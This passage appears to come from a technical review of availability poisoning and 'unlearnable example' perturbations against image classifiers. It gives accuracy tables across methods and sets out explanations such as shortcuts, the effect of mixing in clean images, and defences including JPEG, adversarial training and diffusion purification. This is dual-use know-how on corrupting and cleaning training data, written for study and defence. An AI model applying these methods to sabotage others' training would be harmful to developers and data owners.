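| Clean images | 94.56 | 93.62 | 93.86 |
| Random noise | 90.52 | – | – |
| Gradient matching | 53.67 | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 31.10 | – | – |
| Error-minimizing | 19.85 | 26.94 | 32.53 |
| Error-maximizing | 6.25 | 16.84 | 12.45 |
| Autoregressive | – | 11.75 | 10.95 |
| One altered pixel | – | – | 27.24 |
| CUDA | – | – | 21.89 |
| IRP | – | – | 10.39 |

The first column comes from a training recipe adapted from a popular public code repository. The attackers did not use this recipe to make the perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 100 passes in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.1 that they cut tenfold halfway through. They limited the overall size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Their limit allows about 4.6 levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly. One of their tables swaps the error-minimizing and error-maximizing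 figures, and the figures here match their other two tables. Huang and colleagues used a per-pixel limit of 8/255 for the error-minimizing and error-maximizing methods, and their error-maximizing figure appears to be for the class-targeted version.

Results for the error-minimizing method ranged from 20% to 33% across papers, so a ten-point gap between methods from different papers means little. Within each paper, though, the error-maximizing method beat the error-minimizing one, and autoregressive noise beat both wherever it was tested.

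The one-pixel method changes the same pixel in every image of a class. A network that could reach 94% accuracy on clean images got 27% after training on images with one of their 1,024 pixels changed.

The perturbations also work on other architectures. Fowl and colleagues made theirs on ResNet-18, and the accuracy of four other convolutional networks fell to between 6% and 11%. The autoregressive noise cut the accuracy of six other architectures to between 9% and 20%, with the highest figure for a vision transformer, which the noise was not designed to fool.

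### Larger images and newer methods

The most striking large-scale result is from Fowl and colleagues, whose class-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 1.45% on the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million training images. Most other comparisons use ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset on which guessing gives 1% accuracy. *Unlearnable Examples* allowed larger changes on this subset, up to 16/255.

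In Huang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 reached 77.66% accuracy when trained on clean images, 6.32% with error-minimizing perturbations, 8.18% with error-maximizing ones, 6.10% with CUDA and 1.98% with IRP. They altered only a fifth of the dataset for the error-minimizing and error-maximizing tests because generating the perturbations took so long, so part of those two drops may come from the smaller training set. The pixel method was much less effective here. Even with five altered pixels, accuracy stayed at 51.00%, which they attribute to the random cropping and resizing that developers commonly use on larger images.

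IRP also lowers accuracy more than the other methods tested when the developer first trains a network without labels and then fits a linear layer on top. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 43.24% accuracy with IRP and 66.58% with CUDA, the next most effective method. However, the other methods all date from 2023 or earlier. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe two methods from 2025. Enhanced unlearnable examples combine filters with changes to single pixels and remain effective under adversarial training, while ARMOR makes perturbations that remain effective under data augmentation, the random edits that developers apply to images during training.

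### Why this does not contradict the resistance to added poison

The models in these experiments trained only on altered images. When an attacker adds poison to a clean dataset instead, the clean images keep pulling the weights back. In Lu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 lost 17 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when half of its training set was poison. Altering every image removes the clean gradient from the reachability equation, so the attacker doesn't have to cancel it.

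Researchers have used gradient matching both to add poisoned images to a training set and to change every image in it, which allows a rough comparison. Adding poison at a 3% ratio lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.01 points. Changing every image lowered accuracy by 38 to 56 points, even though the limit on pixel changes was much stricter.

The attacker's search is also easier. The error-maximizing method raises the loss on the training data, the same objective that failed for added poison. It does more damage than the methods designed to predict how the victim's weights will respond, even though it makes no such prediction.

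The victim networks also fit their training data well. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images in their original form. Nothing in the training set penalized the network for relying on the perturbations. Including a modest share of clean images adds that penalty and removes most of the damage.

Clean examples help a model recognize a class only if they come from that class. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, so the developer had plenty of clean faces to learn from but none of those people. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%, compared with 16% for error-minimizing perturbations.

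Earlier training on other images seems to help the victim too. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained ResNet-50, it reached 76.56% accuracy on error-maximizing CIFAR-10 images and 57.95% on autoregressive ones, far above the results for ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The architectures also differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Older copies pose a similar problem for people protecting their own photographs, because a developer who saved the originals before the owner altered them still has clean data.

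## Why do altered training images work only when nearly all of them are altered?

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing perturbations. The network classified 24.82% of clean test images correctly when every training image was perturbed, and 82.15% when a fifth of the training images were left clean.

### Perturbations as shortcuts

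*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the perturbations work as shortcuts, easy patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in normal data. Shortcuts also occur naturally, as when a network recognizes cows by the grass behind them and fails when the grass is missing. A network that can predict the label from the perturbation has little left to learn from the image itself.

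To test this, Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained simple models on the perturbations alone. The table shows the percentage of this training data that the models could fit.

| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Autoencoder perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
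| Error-minimizing perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Perturbations are linearly separable if a linear model can sort them all into the right classes. These methods have quite different objectives, but they all produced perturbations that were linearly separable or nearly so.

Yu and colleagues then made synthetic noise that has this property without using any image or trained network. For CIFAR-10, each class gets its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube, and each image gets a random point near its class's corner. The method turns the point's 25 numbers into 25 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, crops the result to the size of the image, and weakens it until it is hard to see. Making this noise took under 3 seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing or error-maximizing perturbations. The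 noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

They concluded that linear separability is enough for an attack to succeed, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. When they used the same procedure to generate linearly separable noise pixel by pixel instead of in patches, test accuracy stayed high, apparently because the developer's random cropping and flipping disrupted the pattern. A shortcut therefore also has to withstand the random changes made to images during ordinary training.

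Other tests show that the networks follow the perturbation. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) added perturbations to test images. Across four kinds of class-wise perturbation, networks classified 86% to 100% of the images correctly when the perturbation matched the image's class, and at most 6.4% when it belonged to the next class.

Liu and colleagues added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen test images. Networks trained on autoregressive noise gave 99.52% of these images the perturbation's label. For robust error-minimizing noise, the figure was only about 18%, so each of these perturbations may work as a shortcut only when combined with the image it was made for.

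### Real features under the wrong labels

Fowl and colleagues explained error-maximizing perturbations differently. A dog photograph perturbed towards "cat" contains features that help a network recognize cats, but the network being trained learns to associate them with the label "dog".

They tested this by relabeling each altered image with the class that the attacker's own network gave it, so the altered dog was labeled "cat". They then trained a new ResNet-18 on the relabeled images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 75.69%, compared with 6.25% under the original labels, so the alterations could not have been meaningless noise.

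The new labels came from a trained network, so they might have passed on some of its knowledge whatever the images showed. To check, Fowl and colleagues had the same network label photographs of house numbers and trained on those. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not comparable, which suggests that the useful content was in the altered images. (A developer can't use this trick as a repair, because it requires the attacker's network.)

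The two explanations are compatible because error-maximizing perturbations are almost linearly separable, so they can serve as shortcuts too. But these shortcuts consist of features that also occur in clean images.

### What the network learns beneath the shortcut

If altered images taught a network only a shortcut, its features would be useless for normal photographs. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). They trained a ResNet-18 for 60 passes over the altered data and saved its weights after each pass. For each saved network, they trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images and kept the other layers fixed. Doing the same with an untrained network, whose features are random, gave 35.97% accuracy. The table shows the best result for each kind of perturbation.

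| Perturbation | Accuracy with a new last layer (%) | Gain over random features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 69.99 | +34.02 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79 | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12 | +21.15 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 43.31 | +7.34 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56 | +3.59 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09 | −1.88 |

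This test separates the two explanations better than the other tests do. With error-maximizing perturbations, the network's features kept improving throughout training, as expected if the perturbations contain real features under wrong labels. With autoregressive and random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes, then lost them as training continued. With error-minimizing perturbations, it had almost no useful features, which fits the idea that these perturbations act only as a shortcut.

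These accuracies are less impressive than they look because they come from the best of 60 saved networks. A developer with 5,000 clean images could also usually do better by training on those alone, which gave 81% to 82% accuracy in three of the studies discussed below. The result matters more for privacy, since the networks extracted information from pictures that the perturbations were supposed to protect.

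The same paper found that linear separability isn't necessary either. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet these perturbations cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. As the previous section described, a small convolutional network can separate them perfectly. The more general requirement seems to be that the perturbation is easier for the network to learn than the image's content.

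Liu and colleagues still think linearity plays a special role. In 41 seconds, they made perturbations using only a linear classifier, and these cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77%. They argue that such perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear one. As evidence, they applied a one-step adversarial change of 1/255 to the test images. A network trained on half altered and half clean data lost 44.4 points of accuracy, compared with 28.0 for one trained on clean data alone. All eight methods they tested made this drop larger.

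The evidence is indirect, though, because a network that has learned to use faint patterns would be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it had become more linear. Also, one of the largest increases came from autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't separate.

### Mixing in clean images

The next table gives ResNet-18's percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained the clean-only networks separately for each method, so that column shows the range across five runs. When none of the training images were altered, accuracy was 91.45%.

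| Share altered | Clean images left | Clean part alone | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted | Synthetic | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 90.39–91.78 | 91.95 | 91.41 | 91.88 | 91.91 |
| 40% | 30,000 | 88.74–90.38 | 89.41 | 91.03 | 89.43 | 91.13 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 83.95–87.69 | 87.07 | 88.19 | 85.88 | 87.80 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 78.96–81.30 | 82.15 | 83.92 | 81.62 | 84.96 |
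| 90% | 5,000 | 68.78–71.12 | 70.37 | 80.40 | 74.30 | 79.55 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 24.82 | 19.11 | 23.92 | 17.57 |

Altering the first 80% of the images lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points, while altering the last 10% lowered it by 46 to 62. With up to 80% of the images altered, training on the mixed data gave about the same accuracy as training on the clean images alone, or slightly higher. Most of the loss in that range therefore comes from having fewer clean images, and a network can do quite well with a fraction of CIFAR-10.

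Even the small gains may come partly from extra training steps, since clean-only networks train on a smaller dataset and so take fewer steps per pass. When Liu and colleagues repeated the clean 40% of the images to fill the dataset to its normal size, clean-only accuracy was 88.56%, as high as for any of the mixtures in the 60% row.

Other researchers ran the same comparison with 90% of the images altered.

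| Study and perturbation | Dataset | Clean 10% alone | Clean 10% plus altered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, error-maximizing | CIFAR-10 | 82.30 | 85.34 |
| Fowl and colleagues, error-maximizing | ImageNet | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| Yu and colleagues, error-minimizing | CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, synthetic | CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, autoregressive | CIFAR-10 | 81.01 | 76.13 |
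| Liu and colleagues, autoregressive | CIFAR-10 | 69–71 | 79.55 |

Adding images altered with autoregressive noise seemed to help in one result and hurt in the other, but the accuracies of the networks trained on the mixed data differ by only about three points. The clean-only networks differ more, reaching 81% with one training recipe and about 70% with the other. Whether altered images seem to help or hurt therefore depends heavily on how accurate the developer's network would have been without them.

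Adding altered images to clean ones lowered accuracy most when very few clean images were left. With 5% of CIFAR-10 clean, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 74.97% accuracy from the clean images alone and 62.69% after adding images altered with autoregressive perturbations, though the second figure varied by several points between runs. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that adding images altered with its own perturbations pushed accuracy slightly below the clean-only level when 10% to 30% of the data was altered, and raised it a little at the other proportions.

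### Why a few clean images are enough

In a mixed training set, the network learns the perturbation pattern early because it is easy to learn. The loss on the altered images then falls towards zero, and so does their gradient. Clean images don't contain the pattern, so their loss stays high until the network learns to recognize their content, and most of the remaining gradient comes from them. The finished network can use both the perturbation and the content, so it can still classify test images, which have only content.

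Liu and colleagues put part of this argument into a formula. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient on the clean images, $g_u$ the average gradient on the altered ones, λ the altered share and $\eta$ the step size. One small training step changes the loss on the clean images by about

$$-\eta\left[(1-\lambda)\,\|g_c\|^2 + \lambda\; g_c\cdot g_u\right]$$

The first term always lowers the clean loss. The second depends on the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the second term is zero, and the altered images neither raise nor lower the clean loss.

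Suppose 80% of the images are altered, the step size is 0.1 and the clean gradient $g_c$ has length 1. If the gradients from the clean and altered images are perpendicular, each step lowers the clean loss by 0.02, compared with 0.1 when training on the clean images alone. But a pass over the full dataset has five times as many steps as a pass over the clean images, so the progress per pass is about the same.

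To stop the network from learning the clean images, the altered images would need to produce a gradient that opposes $g_c$ and is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ times as strong. When half the images are altered, this gradient must be at least as strong as $g_c$. The minimum falls to a quarter of the strength of $g_c$ when 80% are altered, and to one nineteenth when 95% are. This may be why autoregressive noise did the most harm when 5% of the data was clean.

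Images that the network already fits produce too little gradient to counter the gradient from clean images when only a moderate share is altered. Gradient Canceling instead builds its poison to supply an opposing gradient. At a poison share of 50%, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 18 points, while altering half of the images lowered accuracy by one to three points in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

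The formula holds for any small step, but the evidence that the gradients are perpendicular is weaker. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between them for eight methods while training on fully altered data. After ten passes, the cosine was between −0.09 and 0.01, close to perpendicular. In the first few passes it was near 1 for several methods, so altered and clean images pushed the weights in almost the same direction. This is consistent with the useful features that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found early in training. The argument is about mixed data, but none of these measurements used it.

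### When the clean images belong to other classes

Clean images help a model only with the classes they belong to, as the face recognition test in the previous section showed. Yu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by altering every image in some classes and none in the others. When they added synthetic noise to one class, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the rest. When they altered five classes, it was 2.9% on those and 93.2% on the rest.

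Overall accuracy in the five-class test was therefore about 48%. Accuracy was 92.9% when the same number of altered images were chosen at random from all ten classes. In the five-class test, the network learned nothing about the altered classes from the clean half of the data. It learned to recognize those classes by their noise, so it put their clean test images into other classes.

*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found the same pattern with newer perturbations. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the altered classes but was largely unaffected on the others.

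Yu and colleagues also ran the face recognition test with synthetic noise, altering the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people. The network recognized those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80%. People who want to protect their photographs therefore need to alter nearly all of their own, even if those are a small part of the dataset. Lowering the network's accuracy overall requires altering nearly every image in many classes.

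## Which countermeasures recover accuracy from altered training images?

A developer can usually recover most of the accuracy lost to altered images, sometimes with one processing step that takes little compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several defences on the same altered copies of CIFAR-10 in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, in percent. The "Unaltered" column shows how much accuracy a developer loses by applying each defence to unaltered data. The error-maximizing perturbations are the class-targeted kind.

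| Defence | Unaltered | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Robust error-minimizing | Autoregressive | One altered pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 12.26 | 25.44 | 22.43 | 12.50 | 22.03 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.17 | 84.43 | 83.89 | 86.01 | 82.01 | 9.48 |
| Grayscale | 92.74 | 19.50 | 21.50 | 62.35 | 36.18 | 19.43 |
| JPEG compression | 85.47 | 85.61 | 84.99 | 84.40 | 84.97 | 77.33 |
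| Adversarial augmentation | 92.27 | 67.11 | 55.84 | 64.99 | 49.14 | 64.02 |
| Diffusion model | 89.61 | 89.54 | 89.13 | 86.06 | 89.64 | 71.62 |
| Two-stage autoencoder | 93.29 | 91.42 | 90.48 | 86.38 | 91.77 | 88.95 |

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to raise the loss, works against altered images because the developer's perturbation can undo the owner's. Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the owner's change, $\rho$ the developer's change and $r$ the limit on the developer's change. If $r$ is at least as large as the owner's limit, then

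$$\ell(x,\,y;\,w)\;\le\;\max_{\|\rho\|_\infty\le r}\;\ell(x+\delta+\rho,\,y;\,w)$$

The inequality holds because $\rho=-\delta$, which restores the original image, is one of the changes the developer's search may pick. Training lowers the right-hand side, so it also puts a ceiling on the loss for originals that the developer has never seen. (PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the guarantee is approximate too.)

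Owners usually limit their changes to 8/255, so the guarantee requires $r = 8/255$. Adversarial training with that bound on either error-minimizing or error-maximizing images gave about 84% accuracy. The same training on unaltered images gave 85.17%, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the defence itself. In practice, half the bound is often enough. At 4/255, Huang and colleagues got 89.31% on error-minimizing images and 85.67% on error-maximizing ones. The same training on clean images gave 89.57%, and ordinary training gave 93.86%.

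The guarantee doesn't hold when the owner changes a pixel by more than the bound, as the one-pixel method does. With adversarial training, the network trained on those images reached only 9.48% accuracy, compared with 22.03% without it.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image also takes about eleven gradient computations per training step instead of one, and the developer must repeat this extra computation for every network. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data from 80.52% to 55.94%.

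### Compression

Compression removes the fine detail that carries many perturbations. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) reported that simple compression worked against twelve attack methods. They used grayscale conversion, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each colour with fewer levels.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size that depends on the pattern. At quality 10, a very low setting, the steps for brightness range from 50 to 255. Random noise of 8 levels per pixel adds about 8 to the strength of each pattern, which is usually too little to change the rounded value. An edge where the brightness jumps by 100 levels halfway across a block gives one pattern a strength of about 360, which is too large to round to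 zero.

JPEG compression brought accuracy to about 85% for networks trained on error-minimizing, error-maximizing and autoregressive images. It can't do much better, because its rounding also removes real detail, and a network trained on compressed clean images reaches only about 85%. Smooth patterns survive the rounding better. *The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) reports 69.03% with JPEG against synthetic noise made of flat patches.

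Grayscale conversion lowers accuracy on clean images by less than two points, but its results against poisoned images vary widely. It replaces the three colour values with a weighted average, so a perturbation that raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 almost vanishes (0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04). A perturbation that shifts all three colours in the same direction is unaffected. Against error-minimizing images, Dolatabadi and colleagues got 92.09% accuracy with grayscale, while Yu, Wang and colleagues got 19.50%. Their undefended accuracies also differed, at 24.85% and 12.26%, so the two groups probably generated somewhat different noise under the same name. Both found that grayscale fails against error-maximizing perturbations, with accuracies of 9.57% and 21.50%.

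### Augmentation

Developers can disrupt a perturbation with stronger versions of the random edits they already apply during training. The table shows Dolatabadi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, again as percent accuracy.

| Augmentation | Unaltered | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 94.50 | 24.85 | 7.86 |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 94.39 | 23.79 | 9.73 |
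| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 95.16 | 25.30 | 7.45 |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 94.87 | 51.48 | 30.09 |
| Fast AutoAugment (searches for a good mix of edits) | 95.11 | 56.31 | 20.39 |

Cutout and CutMix leave much of each image untouched, so the pattern remains easy to find. The best of these methods recovered less than half of the lost accuracy against error-minimizing images. *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with DeepAA, which stacks several layers of learned edits. On error-minimizing images, DeepAA raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 25.08% to 56.05% and that of a larger network from 21.38% to 66.14%. On face photographs, where undefended accuracy was below 2%, five networks reached between 36% and 49%.

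Adversarial augmentation generates several random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Against error-minimizing images, it reached 67.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 3.82% on the ImageNet subset, where accuracy without it was 1.08%.

Stopping training early takes no extra computation, but it helps mainly against error-maximizing perturbations. Dolatabadi and colleagues' network, trained on images with those perturbations, reached 67.13% accuracy at its best point in training and 7.86% at the end. When they trained on error-minimizing images, the best accuracy was only 27.23%. Finding the best point to stop also requires some clean images to test on.

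### Purification

Dolatabadi and colleagues cleaned altered images before training with a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images. They first mix the altered image $\tilde{x}$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\tilde{x}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. They then run the diffusion model backwards from $x_t$ to remove the noise. After 100 of the 1,000 steps in a standard schedule, the noise has a typical size of about 41 brightness levels. It swamps a perturbation of at most 8 levels but leaves the main shapes visible. The model fills in the lost detail with what natural images usually contain, which doesn't include the owner's pattern.

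Too few steps leave the perturbation in place, and too many erase the content. Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved that larger perturbations need more noise. They conclude that an owner can't have both invisible changes and lasting protection.

With this method, their ResNet-18 reached 90.95% accuracy when trained on error-minimizing images and 90.71% when trained on error-maximizing ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues got similar figures, but when they doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255, accuracy on robust error-minimizing images fell from 86.06% to 52.26%. Accuracy on error-maximizing images changed little.

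A developer with enough clean CIFAR-10 images to train a diffusion model hardly needs the altered ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues addressed this objection by instead using a public diffusion model trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the results were about as good.

The two-stage autoencoder of Yu, Wang and colleagues needs no clean data. It compresses each image into a small internal code, then reconstructs the image from that code. Patterns that differ sharply between classes but vary little within a class make the strongest shortcuts, and Yu, Wang and colleagues showed mathematically that the compression distorts these patterns most.

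1. The autoencoder trains on the altered images with a very narrow code. Its reconstructions are blurry, and most of the perturbation stays in the difference between each image and its reconstruction.
2. A second decoder, which has one learned vector per class, predicts this difference. The developer subtracts the prediction from the image.
3. A fresh autoencoder with a wider code trains on the results. The developer subtracts its prediction as well and keeps the final reconstruction.

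It scored highest on nearly every attack in the first table. Against the one-pixel method, the initial subtraction raised accuracy from 51.71% to 88.95%.

### Sidestepping the labels

A shortcut works by predicting the label, so a developer can counter it by learning features without labels. The developer trains the network to give similar features to differently edited copies of the same image, then fits a linear layer on top. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 88.45% accuracy when trained this way on error-minimizing CIFAR-10 images, 75.77% on error-maximizing ones and 90.55% on clean ones. Contrastive poisoning, an attack designed against such training, lowered accuracy to 73.08%, but ordinary training with labels on the same images still gave 93.59%.

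Face recognition systems often use a frozen, pretrained network to turn photographs into features, then return the name attached to the most similar stored photograph. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested this setup against Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs before people post them. Fawkes had been downloaded more than 500,000 times.

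Networks that resist these tools can be slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined a resistant network with their most accurate one. The system uses the most accurate network first and switches to the resistant one only when the first match is weak, which happened for under 2% of unaltered photographs. On those photographs, the combined system was as accurate as the most accurate network alone, and it kept most of the resistance.

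### Perturbations built to survive

Robust unlearnable examples, introduced in 2022, are designed to withstand adversarial training. Huang and colleagues measured 34.45% accuracy on them with adversarial training at 4/255, compared with 89.31% on ordinary error-minimizing images. With adversarial training at 8/255, the bound that the inequality requires, Yu, Wang and colleagues got 86.01%. Accuracy fell to 35.41% when they doubled the owner's limit to 16/255. JPEG, label-free training and both purification methods worked against the original version on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, purifying robust examples with Dolatabadi and colleagues' diffusion model gave only 39.79% accuracy, compared with 80.05% for clean data.

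ARMOR is designed to survive data augmentation, much as robust examples are designed to survive adversarial training. It computes error-minimizing perturbations on augmented images, using for each class whichever of 17 augmentations changes the direction of the training gradient least. Networks that gain more from augmentation produced better perturbations, so the surrogate network has an added module that compares distant parts of the image. Without strong augmentation, ResNet-18 reached 12.85% accuracy when trained on ARMOR images and 25.08% when trained on ordinary error-minimizing ones. Gong and colleagues report that under augmentation, ARMOR cut accuracy by as much as 60% more than older methods did.

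They also found that ARMOR resists adversarial training. Its changes to the images are still small, so the inequality applies, but it helps only if the network can fit the worst-case images. Their comparisons included five kinds of augmentation, one of them a modified form of JPEG, but not purification with a diffusion model or an autoencoder.

Huang and colleagues' IRP goes furthest. Its filters can change a pixel by more than 8/255, so the inequality gives the developer no guarantee at the usual bound. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under the defences they tried. The compression column combines grayscale and JPEG.

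| Perturbation | No defence | Adversarial training, 4/255 | Mixup | Compression | Label-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 32.53 | 89.31 | 54.19 | 82.12 | 88.45 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 18.91 | 34.45 | 23.27 | 80.04 | 86.70 |
| Error-maximizing | 12.45 | 85.67 | 33.27 | 81.10 | 75.77 |
| CUDA | 21.89 | 48.58 | 21.75 | 21.94 | 66.58 |
| IRP | 10.39 | 32.21 | 16.03 | 29.42 | 43.24 |

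None of these defences did much against IRP. The best of them, label-free training, reached less than half of its accuracy on clean data. Huang and colleagues did not test diffusion or autoencoder purification in this comparison, and a method that learns to subtract an added pattern may not work against a filter.

### The owner publishes once

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that better perturbations can't protect people in the long run, because the company can choose its training method after the photographs have been altered. Once a company has scraped a photograph, the owner can't change the perturbation in it, but the company can wait years for a better training method. If a new method defeats the perturbations used up to a certain date, the company can train on photographs from before that date and ignore later ones. A new perturbation tool protects only new photographs, and a face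 changes slowly enough that old ones stay useful.

They tested the argument on 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person altered all of their training photographs, and the system had to recognize that person in unaltered ones. With a standard network, the error rate rose from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

Waiting for newer networks was enough to defeat both Fawkes and LowKey. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the network it was built against but failed against MagFace, which was published a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. Upgrading Fawkes did not restore protection either. When a person had altered half of their photographs with the old version and half with the new one, the error rate was 6%, even on the network that the new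 version targets.

If an image-altering tool is public, a company can run it right away on photographs of other people and train its network to give the altered and original versions similar features. After this training, people who used such tools were no harder to recognize than anyone else.

This test used a fixed feature network, which is easier to replace than a classifier trained from scratch on altered data. But the history of CIFAR-10 perturbations looks similar. Robust unlearnable examples appeared in 2022, and within a year JPEG compression had largely removed their effect.

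The argument is weaker for data that loses its value quickly. A company that must wait three years to use this season's product photographs may never train on them, so a perturbation that lasts three years may be enough. Owners could also add secret randomness for each user, so that a company can't learn to resist everyone's perturbations by studying one copy of the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem, and it wouldn't stop a company that waits.

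A secret key like the one in Zhu and colleagues' scheme doesn't guarantee protection either, even if the owner changes it every month. The key controls the owner's restoration tool, but a purification method that learns the pattern from the images doesn't need it. The owner's best course is probably to treat perturbations as temporary protection, keep unaltered copies offline, and rely on contracts and law for anything that must stay protected. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise conclude that people need legislation.

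### Checking a suspect dataset

Suppose a developer has scraped 50,000 labelled photographs in ten classes and suspects that the owners altered them. The best first test is to train a network normally, then test it on 5,000 scraped photographs held out of training and on 500 new ones, 50 per class, that the developer has taken and no owner could have altered. If the network does well on the scraped test images and badly on the new ones, it has learned something that exists only in the scraped data. An accuracy of 20% on 500 photographs has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the gap will be obvious.

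A gap could also mean that the new photographs look different, for example because of the camera. To check, the developer trains again on JPEG copies of the scraped images. Compression can remove a perturbation, but it is unlikely to make one camera's pictures resemble another's. The table gives rough expectations based on the CIFAR-10 results above.

| Scraped test images | New photographs | New photographs, after training on JPEG copies | Likely explanation |
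|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94% | 85% | No effective alteration |
| Near 100% | 8–25% | 83–85% | Small perturbations on nearly every image |
| Near 100% | 10–20% | 20–30% | Filtered images, or new photographs that are too different |

The developer should check each class separately, because owners who altered only some classes leave accuracy on the others normal.

Without any trustworthy photographs, the developer can fit a linear model to the raw pixels in minutes. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy far above the roughly 50% that such a model reaches on clean images is a warning sign. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that this test can reveal altered data, but it could miss autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't separate.

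A developer who finds no gap shouldn't compress the images as a precaution, because compression can lower accuracy. When 20% of CIFAR-10 carried error-minimizing perturbations, Huang and colleagues' network reached 94.02% accuracy with no defence, while Yu, Wang and colleagues' network reached only 85.03% with JPEG compression.

A better approach for mixed data is to find the altered images and purify only those. Yu, Wang and colleagues used their autoencoder to estimate the perturbation and added it to every image. A network trained on the result classified the original altered images correctly and the original clean ones badly, which distinguished the two groups. With 20% of the images altered, this method identified all 10,000 of them but also flagged about 4,100 clean ones. After purification, accuracy was 93.50%. With 80% altered, it was 92.26%, compared with 85.75% for Huang and colleagues'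 undefended network.

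## Do large networks absorb poison by memorizing it?

Better attacks removed only part of deep networks' apparent resistance to added poison. One explanation for the rest is that an overparameterized network may fit a bad example by changing its predictions only for inputs very close to that example. A linear model has a single boundary for all inputs, so fitting the example moves the boundary for other inputs too.

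Suppose each input is a single number. The training points −3, −2 and −1 belong to the negative class, and 1, 2 and 3 to the positive class. An attacker adds another point from the positive class but labels it negative. The table compares a linear model, fitted by least squares to classes coded as −1 and +1, and a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point.

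| Position of the bad point | Inputs the linear model gets wrong | Inputs the nearest-neighbour rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 to 0.84 | 2.25 to 2.75 |
| 10 | 0 to 6.17 | above 6.5 |

The nearest-neighbour rule memorizes its training set by design. With the bad point at 10, it still classifies all six clean points correctly, while the linear model gets all three positive ones wrong. With the bad point at 2.5, the damage to the two models is similar.

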